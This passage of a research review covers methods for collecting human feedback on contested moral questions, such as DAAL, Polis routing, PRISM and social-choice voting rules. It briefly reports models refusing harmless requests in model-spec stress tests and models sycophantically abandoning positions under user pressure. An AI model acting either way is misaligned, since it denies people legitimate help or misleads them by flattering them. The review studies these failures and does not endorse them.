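Ali and colleagues then trained seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the toxicity ratings. They prepared the ratings in five ways and used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to score the toxicity of the trained models' responses from 0 to 1. The number of labels for full agreement is estimated from the overall rate of disagreement.

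| What the researchers kept | Labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| The average rating, rounded | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| The most common rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Only items with full agreement | About 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than keeping only the most common rating, and six times as much as keeping only the items with full agreement. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement provides useful information and that removing it weakens training.

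The average rating complicates that conclusion. It hides disagreement as thoroughly as a majority vote does, since five people at each extreme average out to "neutral", yet it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. The benefit seems to have come from using the information in all the ratings. With three raters and five options, all three ratings often differ, and the researchers then picked one at random. That may be why using the most common rating did hardly better than using one rater's opinion.

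Keeping only the agreed items is the condition most like a strategy that avoids contested questions, and it had the worst result by far. But it left the models with about a twentieth of the labels. Without a comparison on 260 randomly chosen items, we can't tell how much of the loss came from the missing disagreement and how much from the small dataset. The researchers had also already settled on lower toxicity as a goal, and it doesn't measure whether a model represents the people who disagreed.

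Another part of the study gives cleaner evidence that it matters who supplies the feedback, because Ali and colleagues used the same number of ratings from each group. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a response a higher toxicity rating. Responses from models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than responses from models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by about five percentage points. These changes in behaviour are small but real, although people within each group also disagreed with each other a great deal.

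The evidence on morally contested questions is indirect. Nobody has trained one chatbot with such questions in its feedback and another without them, then compared how well the two serve people on each side. Russo and colleagues found that language models give one-sided verdicts on dilemmas that divide people evenly, as we would expect if training had lacked those cases. But majority labels, or a set of responses that all express the same values, could produce the same one-sidedness in a model whose raters had seen every dilemma.

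## Which selection rules seek out contested cases?

Some selection rules favour contested cases, but they measure different things, such as a wide spread of ratings, opposing predictions for different raters, or conflicting answers from several AI models. In simulations with stored labels, one of these rules usually needed fewer labels than random selection, and choosing a varied set of raters helped when many raters were available. None of the rules reliably separates conflicts of values from other kinds of disagreement. A simpler approach is to ask people to bring up controversial subjects.

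### When high entropy belongs to the question

Uncertainty sampling normally assumes that each question has one true label. Gruber and colleagues point out that when people hold different views, high entropy can come from the task itself rather than from a gap in what the model has learned. The rule would therefore keep requesting votes on the two replies about the dying father even after the model had learned the vote share.

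Gruber and colleagues conclude that uncertainty sampling doesn't suit such tasks. They say the same of rules that select items typical of the pool, because those rules leave out the option of asking several people about one item. Their survey discusses three methods that adapt active learning to disagreement. One compares the model's uncertainty with the raters', and the other two choose the rater as well as the item. Gruber and colleagues also warn that most work treats variation between raters as either all error or all genuine disagreement, although both can occur together.

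### Comparing the model's uncertainty with the raters'

Baumler, Sotnikova and Daumé (2023), in *Which Examples Should be Multiply Annotated?*, propose disagreement-aware active learning (DAAL). It selects the item on which the model's uncertainty differs most from the raters' disagreement:

$$\text{score}(x) = \big|\,H(f(x)) - \hat{h}(x)\,\big|$$

Here $f(x)$ is the main model's predicted distribution of labels for item $x$, $H$ is the entropy of that distribution, and $\hat{h}(x)$ is a second model's forecast of the entropy of the raters' labels. The method works as follows:

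1. The developer picks a small random set of items, asks several raters about each, and calculates the entropy of the labels for each item.
2. The second model learns to predict that entropy from the text alone.
3. The main model trains on every individual label collected so far.
4. The developer requests one more label for the item with the highest score, which may be an item that already has labels, and returns to step 3 until the budget runs out. To save computation, Baumler and colleagues retrained only after every ten labels.

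Suppose the second model forecasts an even split on the two replies about the dying father, which has an entropy of 1 bit. If the main model also predicts an even split, the score is zero and the developer requests no more votes. If the main model gives reply A a 95% chance, its entropy is 0.29 bits, so the score is 0.71 and the pair goes near the top of the queue.

Information gain relies on the model's own estimate of disagreement, so it can skip a contested question if the model wrongly predicts agreement. DAAL estimates disagreement from human labels, and the absolute value in its score makes the score rise when raters are more divided than the model predicts, which in principle corrects the error.

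The score compares only amounts of uncertainty, so it can be zero even when the model predicts the wrong majority. If the model gives reply A a 90% chance of being chosen but 90% of raters would choose reply B, both entropies are 0.47 bits and the score is zero.

Baumler and colleagues tested DAAL by simulating active learning on existing datasets. Whenever a rule requested a label, the simulation returned one of the stored ratings at random. The first dataset contains social-media comments rated on five-point scales for qualities such as respect and dehumanising language. The second contains Wikipedia discussion comments rated for toxicity, tested with ten ratings per comment and with five. The researchers measured Jensen-Shannon divergence, a distance between the predicted and actual distributions of ratings that is zero when the two are identical.

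The table shows how many labels each competing rule needed to match DAAL, as a multiple of the number DAAL used. "Over" means the rule had not matched DAAL by the end of the run.

| Ratings | Chance that two raters differ | Random selection, one label at a time | Uncertainty sampling, one label at a time | Uncertainty sampling, all of an item's labels at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dehumanising language | 69% | 1.80 | over 2.32 | over 7.60 |
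| Respect | 52% | 1.25 | over 1.47 | 3.52 |
| Genocide | 37% | over 1.25 | over 1.28 | over 2.80 |
| Toxicity, ten ratings each | 52% | over 1.20 | over 1.32 | 0.97 |
| Toxicity, five ratings each | 52% | over 1.25 | over 1.36 | 0.90 |

DAAL's largest advantage over random selection was on dehumanising language, where raters disagreed most. It needed about 566 labels to reach the same divergence that random selection reached with 1,022. Toxicity ratings were the exception, with DAAL needing 4% to 11% more labels than uncertainty sampling that collected all of an item's labels at once.

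Baumler and colleagues report that DAAL needs at least 24% fewer labels on average than its strongest competitor. In the table, the best competitor on each set of ratings needed an average of about 23% more labels than DAAL, which means DAAL needed only about 19% fewer.

Disagreement among raters does seem to hurt uncertainty sampling. On the respect ratings, it did worse than random selection when the pool contained every comment. When the researchers kept only comments with unanimous ratings, uncertainty sampling did better if they collected all of a comment's labels at once. If they collected one label at a time, it was ahead of random selection early on but finished about level with it.

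On the toxicity ratings, DAAL first selected mostly comments on which the model was unsure but raters were predicted to agree. Later, it selected mostly comments on which the model was too confident, and about two thirds of its requests in the second half went to comments that already had labels. A developer who ran out of money early would have bought few labels on contested cases.

Their results also bear on whether developers lose more disagreement by selecting questions or by merging votes. On the respect ratings, training on majority labels rather than individual labels made the final predictions about 6% worse with random selection and 14% worse with uncertainty sampling. For these final predictions, keeping the individual labels mattered more than which of the two rules chose the comments.

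DAAL depends on how well its second model predicts disagreement. About 100 comments with three ratings each were enough to train that model on the respect ratings. But Ni and colleagues found that small models trained on human labels predicted disagreement fairly well for hate speech but hardly at all for chatbot responses. DAAL might therefore fail on the comparisons used to train reward models.

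The score also counts any spread of ratings as disagreement, even when the ratings differ only in degree. On the genocide ratings, for example, most votes were either "strongly disagree" or "disagree". The original researchers had already checked the quality of the stored labels, and Baumler and colleagues warn that a real project would need further steps to make sure that the entropy came from disagreement rather than noise.

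### Scoring questions with one output per rater

*ACTOR* (Wang and Plank, 2023) combines active learning with the model design of Davani and colleagues, which has a separate output for each rater. The developer can then choose which rater to ask as well as what to ask about. Wang and Plank compare five ways of choosing.

The table applies the selection rules to two situations with six raters. In the first, the model gives three raters a 95% chance of choosing the reply that permits assisted dying and the other three a 5% chance. In the second, the model has little information about any rater and gives three a 51% chance and the other three a 49% chance. Entropies are in bits.

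| Score | What it measures | Two firm camps | Six unsure predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing, since it picks an item and a rater by chance | – | – |
| Individual entropy | Uncertainty about one rater's answer | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Group entropy | Uncertainty after combining all the outputs into one prediction | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vote variance | Spread of the predicted votes, counted as 0 or 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
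| Mixture | Individual entropy plus group entropy | 1.29 | 2.00 |

Group entropy and vote variance don't distinguish the firm camps from the unsure predictions, and individual entropy and the mixture favour the unsure predictions. Subtracting individual entropy from group entropy would favour the camps, scoring them at 0.71 bits and the unsure predictions at almost zero. This is the same calculation that led to seeking contested questions instead of avoiding them when the rater's group was unknown. Wang and Plank did not test this subtraction. It would be good for finding contested questions but poor for choosing labels from these six people, because the model already predicts their answers confidently.

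They tested the five scores on two hate-speech datasets. One has 1,120 tweets about Brexit and immigration, each labelled by the same six people. The other is the much larger collection of posts that Davani and colleagues used. Group entropy did well overall on both datasets, but on the Brexit tweets, random choice was slightly better at training the model to predict how much raters would disagree. On the larger dataset, all five scores predicted the majority label about equally well.

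Wang and Plank report saving up to 70% of the labelling budget, because results levelled off after the model had used about 30% of the labels. At that point, for example, selection by vote variance had reached an F1 of 52.3 for predicting the majority label, 94% of the 55.8 from using all the labels. The 70% is relative to labelling everything, so it doesn't measure what the choice of score contributed. Random selection might achieve much of the same saving.

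The tests also included BALD on a model with a single output. It and other single-output methods predicted the majority label about as well as the model with separate outputs under random selection, but the model with separate outputs was much better at predicting disagreement. The results cover accuracy but not which posts BALD selected, so we can't tell from them whether it avoided the disputed ones.

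The method requires a record of who gave each label, and the same raters must stay available long enough to train the model's output for each of them. Wang and Plank also do not establish whether the disagreement the model learns would match the disagreement among a different group of people.

### Choosing who answers

A developer can also leave the choice of questions alone and look for raters who are likely to answer differently. van der Meer, Falk and colleagues, in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2024), select a batch of items in each round, at random or by uncertainty, and then select one rater for each item. They compare random choice of the rater with three rules:

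- The label-minority rule finds the label that is rarest in the data so far and picks the available rater who has used it most.
- The semantic-diversity rule picks the rater whose previous items differ most in meaning from the new one.
- The representation-diversity rule summarises each rater by the items they have labelled and the labels they gave, then picks the rater least like the others available.

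Van der Meer and colleagues aim to give minority and majority views equal weight. They take this aim from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a fair society makes its worst-off members as well off as possible. They therefore measure both how well the model predicts the overall distribution and how well it fits the 10% of raters it fits worst.

They used three datasets. The first contains 990 chatbot conversations that 172 people had judged safe, unsafe or unsure, with about 73 judgements per conversation. The second contains 35,000 tweets that 23 people had labelled for moral themes such as care, loyalty and betrayal, with about four raters per tweet. The third is the collection of social-media comments that Baumler and colleagues used, with about three ratings per comment from a pool of 8,000 people.

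The table gives the results for the safety judgements, with items chosen at random. Lower divergence is better. The last column compares the number of labels the best-scoring model used with the number in the full dataset.

| Who answers | F1 for the majority label | Divergence from all raters | Divergence from the worst-served raters | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with ordinary training on all the data | 59.0 | 0.105 | 0.479 | – |
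| Everyone, for each selected item | 59.1 | 0.112 | 0.425 | 0.1% |
| A random rater | 53.2 | 0.100 | 0.453 | 36.8% |
| Label minority | 55.5 | 0.101 | 0.450 | 32.7% |
| Semantic diversity | 61.0 | 0.103 | 0.447 | 35.5% |
| Representation diversity | 58.9 | 0.142 | 0.370 | 30.0% |

Asking a random rater saved more labels than any of the three special rules, so most of the saving seems to come from collecting judgements one at a time for each conversation. The special rules changed which raters the model represented. Representation diversity brought the model much closer to the worst-served raters, but made its predictions of the overall distribution the least accurate in the table.

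Seeking out unusual raters can also exaggerate disagreement. Van der Meer and colleagues compared disagreement among the labels collected for each conversation with disagreement in the full set of judgements. Late in training, the two roughly matched for 64% of conversations with random raters but only 17% with representation diversity, which usually overstated disagreement. They caution that aiming for equal numbers of every label can give too much weight to very small minorities or to noise.

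The choice of rater made little difference on the tweets and social-media comments. Each item had only three or four stored labels, so there were few raters to choose from. Van der Meer and colleagues conclude that the approach needs a large and varied pool of raters. Typical preference datasets, with about three raters per pair of responses, would offer as little choice.

One of the datasets concerns morality, but its raters only identified moral themes. Two people could agree that a tweet about assisted dying expresses care and still disagree about whether assisted dying is right. Van der Meer and colleagues acknowledge that their measures capture how people label, not the full variety of their judgements.

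### Uncertainty sampling against random choice

The same experiments compare uncertainty sampling with choosing items at random, and on the most disputed task random choice needed far fewer ratings. For the dehumanising-language ratings, the table shows the ranges across the four ways of choosing a rater.

| | Random items | Most uncertain items |
|---|---|---|
| Labels saved | 50% to 62.5% | 3% to 7.8% |
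| Divergence from all raters | 0.079 to 0.081 | 0.079 to 0.080 |
| Average divergence from individual raters | 0.394 to 0.398 | 0.384 to 0.389 |
| Divergence from the worst-served raters | 0.478 to 0.489 | 0.506 to 0.513 |

Uncertainty sampling used almost the whole dataset to reach the same overall quality. It fitted the average rater slightly better but the worst-served raters worse. The savings in data depend on when the best-scoring model happened to appear during training, so they are less precise than they look. Still, Baumler and colleagues also found that random selection did better on these ratings.

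Van der Meer and colleagues noticed that, on the moral tweets, the model's fit to individual raters got worse at the start of training with uncertainty sampling. The rule kept selecting tweets that already had labels, to lower their entropy, but more labels couldn't lower it because the raters disagreed. A similar pattern appeared with the social-media comments. After this early decline, uncertainty sampling did slightly better than random choice at predicting the majority label for the care theme, by 0.5 to 2.2 points of F1 depending on the rater rule.

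The safety judgements provide little evidence about how the choice of items affects results. In each round, the batch size was 5% of the available labels or the number of training conversations, whichever was smaller. There were about 58,000 labels for about 790 training conversations, so a batch would contain every conversation under any selection rule. For three of the four ways of choosing a rater, the results were identical whether items were chosen at random or by uncertainty.

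Plain uncertainty sampling therefore selected disputed items too often, rather than avoiding them as suspected, and the extra labels added little information about those items. Information gain should prevent this by subtracting the disagreement, but van der Meer and colleagues did not test it.

### Polis and the routing of statements

Polis is an open-source platform, first developed in 2012, on which people discuss an issue by writing short statements and voting on other people's. Participants see one statement at a time and choose to agree, disagree or pass. Few of them will vote on everything, so the software has to choose which statements to show. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, give each statement $c$ a priority:

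$$\text{priority}(c) = \Big[P_{\text{agree}}(c)\,\big(1-P_{\text{pass}}(c)\big)\,\big(1+E(c)\big)\,\big(1+2^{\,3-N(c)/5}\big)\Big]^2$$

The chance that a statement comes next is proportional to its priority, so any statement can still appear. $P_{\text{agree}}$ and $P_{\text{pass}}$ are the estimated chances that a participant agrees with the statement or passes on it, and $N$ is its number of votes. The last factor is 9 for a new statement, 5 after five votes and 2 after fifteen, and it approaches 1 as votes increase. Because this factor is squared, being new can multiply a statement's priority by up to 81.

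The statement's extremity, $E$, is the factor that favours divisive statements. The software places participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who vote alike close together. Extremity is the distance from the centre of the map to an imaginary participant whose only vote was to agree with that statement. It is large when votes on the statement correlate with votes on many others.

Suppose 100 people have voted on each of two statements and nobody has passed. Ninety-five agree that dying patients deserve good pain relief, and 50 agree that a doctor may help a patient to die. The estimated chances of agreement are 0.94 and 0.50. If the first statement has an extremity of zero, the second needs an extremity above 0.88 to get a higher priority. A statement that only ten people agreed with would need an extremity of nearly 8.

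*Semi Randomly*, a help page from the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, states that more divisive comments are more likely to appear because they help to identify groups of participants. Polis's routing also favors comments that draw consensus, and it can neglect an unpopular view.

Two parts of the formula, extremity and passes, help separate organised disagreement from other kinds. If people vote at random or misread a statement, their votes on it probably won't line up with their other votes, so its extremity stays low. The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* explains that frequent passes suggest unclear wording or irrelevance, but it mentions a debate about whether penalising passes also disadvantages expert statements in technical language. People torn over a moral question might also pass.

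Organised disagreement need not come from values, though. In 2015, almost 2,000 people used Polis to debate regulating Uber in Taiwan, and they split into one group in favour of ride-sharing apps and one against. Some were taxi or Uber drivers whose incomes were at stake. Polis did not yet have comment routing, so the agreement they reached on safety and insurance is not evidence that routing works.

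### Asking people to bring up disputes

The makers of a feedback dataset can include contested subjects without estimating disagreement by asking participants to discuss them. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models and rate the responses. They asked each person to have two conversations about anything, two about something that mattered to them or reflected their values, and two about "something controversial or where people would disagree" in their community, culture or country.

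Participants talked about gender and LGBTQ+ identity, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and abortion significantly more often when they had chosen the controversial conversation type. With no guidance, they more often talked about popular culture, recipes and travel. A dataset built only from unguided conversations would therefore contain fewer moral disputes, even before an acquisition function ranked its contents.

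People also preferred different models depending on the type of conversation. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, ranked highly in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 showed the reverse. Developers who collected feedback only on everyday requests could therefore choose a different model than the one people prefer on disputed subjects.

PRISM lets participants decide what counts as controversial. This brings in disputes that a researcher or a model might not know about, but the topics depend on who takes part. For example, participants from the United States raised abortion more often than those from any other region. Kirk and colleagues also note that the type of conversation doesn't exactly match how subjective the question is.

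The design makes it hard to confirm that a particular question divides people, because participants write their own prompts and few prompts match. Kirk and colleagues did find some groups of matching prompts, including one in which seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists. People's preferences still differed within these groups, but the differences could come from values or from taste in style. Refusals to engage also got lower scores, so a rating on a controversial subject may reflect annoyance at an evasive response more than a view on the issue.

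### Writing scenarios in which values conflict

Selection rules can only choose from the cases in the pool, so another approach is to write new ones. Negatively correlated sampling does this for responses, and the stress tests by Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, do it for users' requests. A model specification is a document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave. The researchers wanted to find requests on which such documents contradict themselves or give too little guidance. Their method has five steps:

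1. They draw 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations.
2. A language model writes a request that brings the two values into conflict, and then two more versions in which the user leans towards one value or the other. After removing refusals and incomplete attempts, this left more than 410,000 scenarios.
3. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI respond to each scenario.
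4. Claude 4 Opus writes a scale of possible responses for each value, from 0 for strongly opposing it to 6 for strongly favouring it, and places the twelve responses on that scale.
5. The researchers calculate the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each value, take the larger of the two, and keep the scenario if it is at least 1.5.

A standard deviation of 1.5 guarantees that at least two models are three or more points apart. If nine models score 5 on respect for a patient's choice and three score 1, the standard deviation is 1.73 and the scenario stays. With a ten-to-two split, the standard deviation is 1.49 and the scenario drops out. The threshold can therefore exclude scenarios in which a small minority of models disagrees sharply with the rest.

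More than 70,000 scenarios passed. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues then had three AI judges check responses by five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification. A majority of the judges found a possible violation by all five models in 1.1% of randomly sampled scenarios, compared with 5.1% of scenarios on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. When the researchers grouped these scenarios by amount of disagreement, the rate rose from 0.7% in the lowest group to 9.7% in the highest. The judges agreed only moderately with each other, partly because they interpreted the specification differently. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a later paper on how models express preferences, treats these results as evidence that stress tests can find cases where a specification doesn't settle a trade-off.

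The selection step resembles query by committee, an older active learning method that selects items on which several models disagree. When one developer trains an ensemble on the same votes, the models' predictions tend to converge as more votes arrive. These twelve models came from four companies with different aims and training data, so their disagreement may persist and doesn't necessarily mean that any of them lacks data.

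Passing the filter also doesn't necessarily mean that people disagree about a scenario. Some scenarios passed because a model had refused a harmless request, such as a study plan for synthetic biology or code that uses a standard programming feature named "unsafe". Others exposed unclear rules. The filter can also miss a public dispute when the models all behave alike. For example, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the researchers consider the subject politically contested.

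The models might also all give the same verdict on assisted dying, since Russo and colleagues found that language models are often one-sided on dilemmas that divide people. The scenarios could still be useful questions for human raters, but a developer who first filtered out those on which models agree might lose some of the most important disputes.

### What each method counts as contested

Suppose half the raters miss a false statement in reply B about the father's treatment options, so the vote on the two replies is even. DAAL would treat the split like a conflict of values, because the entropy is the same. A model with one output per rater could make careless readers look like a group with shared values. In Polis, the votes might stand out less, because missing a false statement probably has little to do with a person's other opinions. The stress tests would detect the split only if the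 models' own responses differed.

| Method | What it counts as contested | Does it separate value conflict from other disagreement? |
|---|---|---|
| DAAL, Baumler and colleagues | A wide forecast spread of ratings, which raises the score only if the model's uncertainty doesn't match | No |
| Group entropy and vote variance, Wang and Plank | An even split or an unsure prediction across the raters' outputs | No, and neither separates firm camps from a lack of data |
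| Choice of rater, van der Meer and colleagues | Nothing directly, since the rules look for raters with unusual labels or histories | No |
| Comment routing, Small and colleagues | Votes that line up with divisions on other statements | Partly, because it gives less weight to confusion and random voting, but conflicts of interest look the same |
| Controversy-guided conversations, Kirk and colleagues | Whatever a participant considers controversial | Only through the participant's judgement |
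| Stress tests, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues | A written conflict between two values on which AI models respond differently | Partly, because each scenario starts from two values, but unclear rules and mistaken refusals also pass |

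## Should human feedback be spent on contested moral questions?

Some human feedback should be spent on contested moral questions. Votes on these questions can show how opinion divides, which groups differ, and when a model should set out several views instead of taking a side. Once the developer knows this, another vote seldom changes how the model should respond, and no number of votes from hired raters can settle who is right. Contested questions also demand more of raters and make it easier for small groups to distort the result.

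### What another vote adds

If a developer already knows that a question divides people, more votes barely improve the estimate. When a share $p$ of $n$ randomly chosen raters picks reply A, the standard error of that share, meaning the typical size of its sampling error, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 votes split evenly, the standard error is 5 percentage points. One more vote lowers it by about 0.025 points, and halving it takes 300 more. A developer who already has 100 votes on the two replies about the dying father would probably learn more by asking about something else.

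Most feedback datasets have only one or a few votes per pair. Even with three votes, the estimated share favoring one response has a standard error of 29 points when opinion is evenly split. Estimating shares within groups takes far more votes. If 100 raters come equally from ten groups, each group's share has a standard error of about 16 points, and reducing that to 5 points for all ten groups takes 1,000 votes. To hear from 100 members of a group that makes up 2% of the population, a developer would have to sample about 5,000 people at random or recruit from the group directly.

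Research on test sets also suggests using more raters per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used simulated data to estimate how many ratings are needed to show that one model matches human judgements better than another. With average error as the measure, it took at least 25 raters per item, even with 1,000 items. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for each rater's habits carrying over from item to item, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 for one dataset and from 9 to 20 for toxicity ratings. These figures are only a rough guide for training a model, which is a different task from comparing two models.

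Asking the same person a second question can be more useful than asking someone new. With only one anonymous vote per person, a divided population can't be distinguished from an indifferent one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that two comparisons per rater make this possible under mild assumptions about the structure of people's preferences.

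A developer can also move votes from agreed questions to disputed ones, as *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests. The combined squared error on two questions is smallest when the developer divides the votes in proportion to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of people who choose one of the two answers. With 100 votes, a 50/50 question would get about 70 and a 95/5 question about 30. This reduces the error by only 13% compared with an equal division, and the developer has to know beforehand which question is disputed. The paper also found that models often underestimate disagreement on the items where opinions are most opposed.

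### Separating disagreement from error

Extra votes are of little use if an apparent dispute comes from careless reading. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested a way to distinguish such errors from real disagreement, using written explanations and a second round of checking. Chew and colleagues later used the VariErr NLI dataset to study raters' consistency.

Four trained raters each read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence made the second true, made it false or left it open. They wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label they chose. At least a month later, the same raters judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations made sense, without seeing who had written it. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

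According to the first sentence in one pair, a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for a preprint, and according to the second, preprints can cost as much as $5. One rater marked the second sentence as true, but in the second round all four raters rejected that rater's explanation, including its author. Another rater marked the sentence as false and later withdrew that judgment, although two other raters still accepted it.

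Removing the errors left 749 of the 878 different labels that the sentence pairs had received. Agreement between raters, corrected for chance, rose from 0.35 to 0.50. The pairs still had an average of 1.5 labels each, so plenty of real variation remained.

The method takes a lot of work. Each rater spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, which adds up to almost 20 minutes per sentence pair. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tried less laborious ways of finding the errors. Of the 100 labels that GPT-4 ranked as most suspect, 46 were errors, close to the 47 found by counting the other raters' approvals. Votes from 100 crowdworkers found only 35, so a larger crowd did not make up for less careful checking. But at least 43 of the other labels GPT-4 flagged were valid labels on pairs with more than one valid label, so deleting all 100 would have removed almost as much real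 disagreement as error.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested the method only on this language task and say they can't be sure that it works on others. It could plausibly help with the replies about the dying father, because a rater who missed the false statement in reply B might notice it when reading someone else's explanation. However, a person who withdraws a moral judgement may have done so because they heard a good argument, in which case their first answer was not an error in the same sense.

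A stricter version of the check would keep a label only if at least two of the other three raters accept its explanation. This would be dangerous on moral questions because it can discard most of the minority's labels. Suppose 70% of raters favour reply A, 30% favour reply B, and everyone approves only explanations for their own side. The check would keep 78% of the votes for A and 22% of the votes for B, so B's share of the remaining votes would fall from 30% to about 11%. Asking raters to review only their own explanations avoids this.

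### Whether the votes have any authority

Raters may have no authority to settle a moral dispute, even if they vote carefully. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that raters can play. In the extension model, they apply the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to consider. In the evidence model, they supply information about a fact or about what a community believes. In the authority model, they have some right to decide how the system behaves, even if the developer disagrees.

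Coyne argues that a lone rater has no right to decide contested moral questions. A random or representative group might, if the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions. OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT don't meet that condition, since the company selected them partly for agreeing with its researchers and described the aim as alignment to its own preferences. Coyne also warns developers against claiming to defer to raters while keeping control, because this appears to shift responsibility for any harm.

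Other philosophical work supports the objection. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) points out that RLHF is mainly a way to implement norms, not to determine what they should be. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) casts doubt on counting everyone's answers equally when people are judging what is right overall rather than just what is good for themselves. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) argues that a good process for choosing principles must be able to cope with widespread moral error, which a simple vote would reproduce.

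Developers already combine votes, so Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that they should choose the method deliberately. The paper recommends using social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual preferences into collective decisions. In one example, 23 people rank three options. Four rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. Three well-known voting rules each pick a different winner.

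| Rule | How it works on these ballots | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Two points for each first place and one for each second place give C 25, B 24 and A 20 | C |
| Instant runoff | C has the fewest first places and drops out, and A then beats B by 12 to 11 | A |
| Ranked pairs | Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so the rule ignores the narrowest majority, A over B | B |

If answer A is for permitting assisted dying, answer B is against it and answer C sets out both views, the rule for combining votes determines the model's answer. That is a good reason to choose the rule openly, but it also weakens any claim that the votes alone settle the matter.

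Some rules can preserve part of the disagreement. Halpern and colleagues describe maximal lotteries, which choose among responses at random. The probabilities are set so that no other lottery would beat this one on average in majority comparisons. For these 23 ballots, the model would give A 27% of the time, B 64% and C 9%. But if one response beats every other, the lottery always selects it, so with only two responses and a 51–49 vote, the 49% would never get the response they prefer.

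Public deliberation has a stronger claim to legitimacy than quick comparisons. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) notes that polls cover few judgements, leave no room for discussion and can be sensitive to wording. In a citizens' assembly, a representative sample of people reason through a contentious issue together. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that people often regard the resulting recommendations as more legitimate than those of ordinary legislatures. Assemblies take a lot of their members' time, so they are better suited to setting a general policy on how a model should discuss assisted dying than to judging thousands of separate replies.

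Rater votes can still be useful even if they have no authority. A 52–48 vote on whether assisted dying is permissible shows that a model calling it permissible is taking a side, even though the vote doesn't settle the question. A developer or an assembly could decide that the model should set out the main views whenever a large enough minority of informed people disagrees. Conitzer and colleagues suggest one way to do this, which is to use voting rules to pick several representative answers and then combine them in a single response.

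Disagreement alone does not justify staying neutral. Coyne's example of a political controversy is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election. People dispute who won, but that question has a factual answer. Coyne would give the public a say in whether the model answers, but not in who won. A large minority might also hold a moral view that the developer has good reason to reject, such as support for racial discrimination.

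### Whether a model would treat the dispute as settled

The main argument for asking contested questions is that a model trained on feedback without disputes may treat those questions as settled. It could still learn both sides of the assisted-dying debate from published arguments, and a written instruction to describe both sides might be enough. But a model that can describe a dispute won't necessarily mention it. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that models may produce polished reconciliations where real disagreement remains, or use safe abstractions to avoid saying whose interests must give way.

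In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue that a model should keep disagreement visible within each conversation, because a system that agrees with every user can look diverse overall without challenging anyone. In their May 2026 test, a user makes a claim and then insists on it without offering new evidence. For example, one user calls mandatory voting authoritarian and then tells the model to just agree. Three independent raters coded the responses.

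| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 198 prompts | GPT-4o, 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Second response moved towards the user's view | 73.2% | 81.4% |
| Revisions that rested on new evidence, an argument or a value | 18.4% | 11.2% |
| Revisions that simply gave in | 49.1% | 62.3% |
| Average score, from 0 to 1 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

The score multiplies three ratings of the second response. The first two, each 0 or 1, measure whether the response acknowledges that its perspective is partial and whether it names the opposing view or evidence. The third, from 0 to 1, measures how good its grounds are for changing or keeping its position. A zero on any rating makes the whole score zero. Averaging the ratings instead would have raised Claude's score from 0.21 to 0.34.

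Claude resisted pressure best on disputed factual claims, scoring 0.34, and worst on personal relationships, scoring 0.14. GPT-4o's scores followed the same order. Both models did best when there were facts to check, which suggests they may resist pressure less well on moral questions.

There are several reasons to read the figures cautiously. Only a third of the users' claims were contested. The rest were broadly correct or broadly incorrect, so moving towards the user was sometimes right. The raters also had to count unclear cases as giving in. Vishwarupe and colleagues call the study illustrative because they wrote the prompts themselves as a stress test and tried only two models.

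The study also didn't compare models trained with and without contested questions. Vishwarupe and colleagues blame the problem on people rewarding agreement in their feedback, and more such feedback could make it worse. If supporters and opponents of assisted dying each choose the reply that agrees with them, the model may learn to agree with whoever is asking. A developer could instead ask raters whether a reply states the opposing view fairly, which both sides might answer the same way.

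### The burden on raters

Moral questions can be hard on the people who answer them. Conitzer and colleagues cite research on kidney allocation in which people became indecisive when their input would have moral implications. If raters earn the same amount for every comparison, they have a reason to rush through the difficult ones.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) studies people who label data with an AI tool. It argues that their effort depends on incentives, so any method for selecting questions should also include a plan for payments and audits. A rater who lets the tool answer a moral question adds the model's opinion to the dataset as if it were a person's. The paper assumes each item has a true label to check against, so audits would be harder to design for moral questions.

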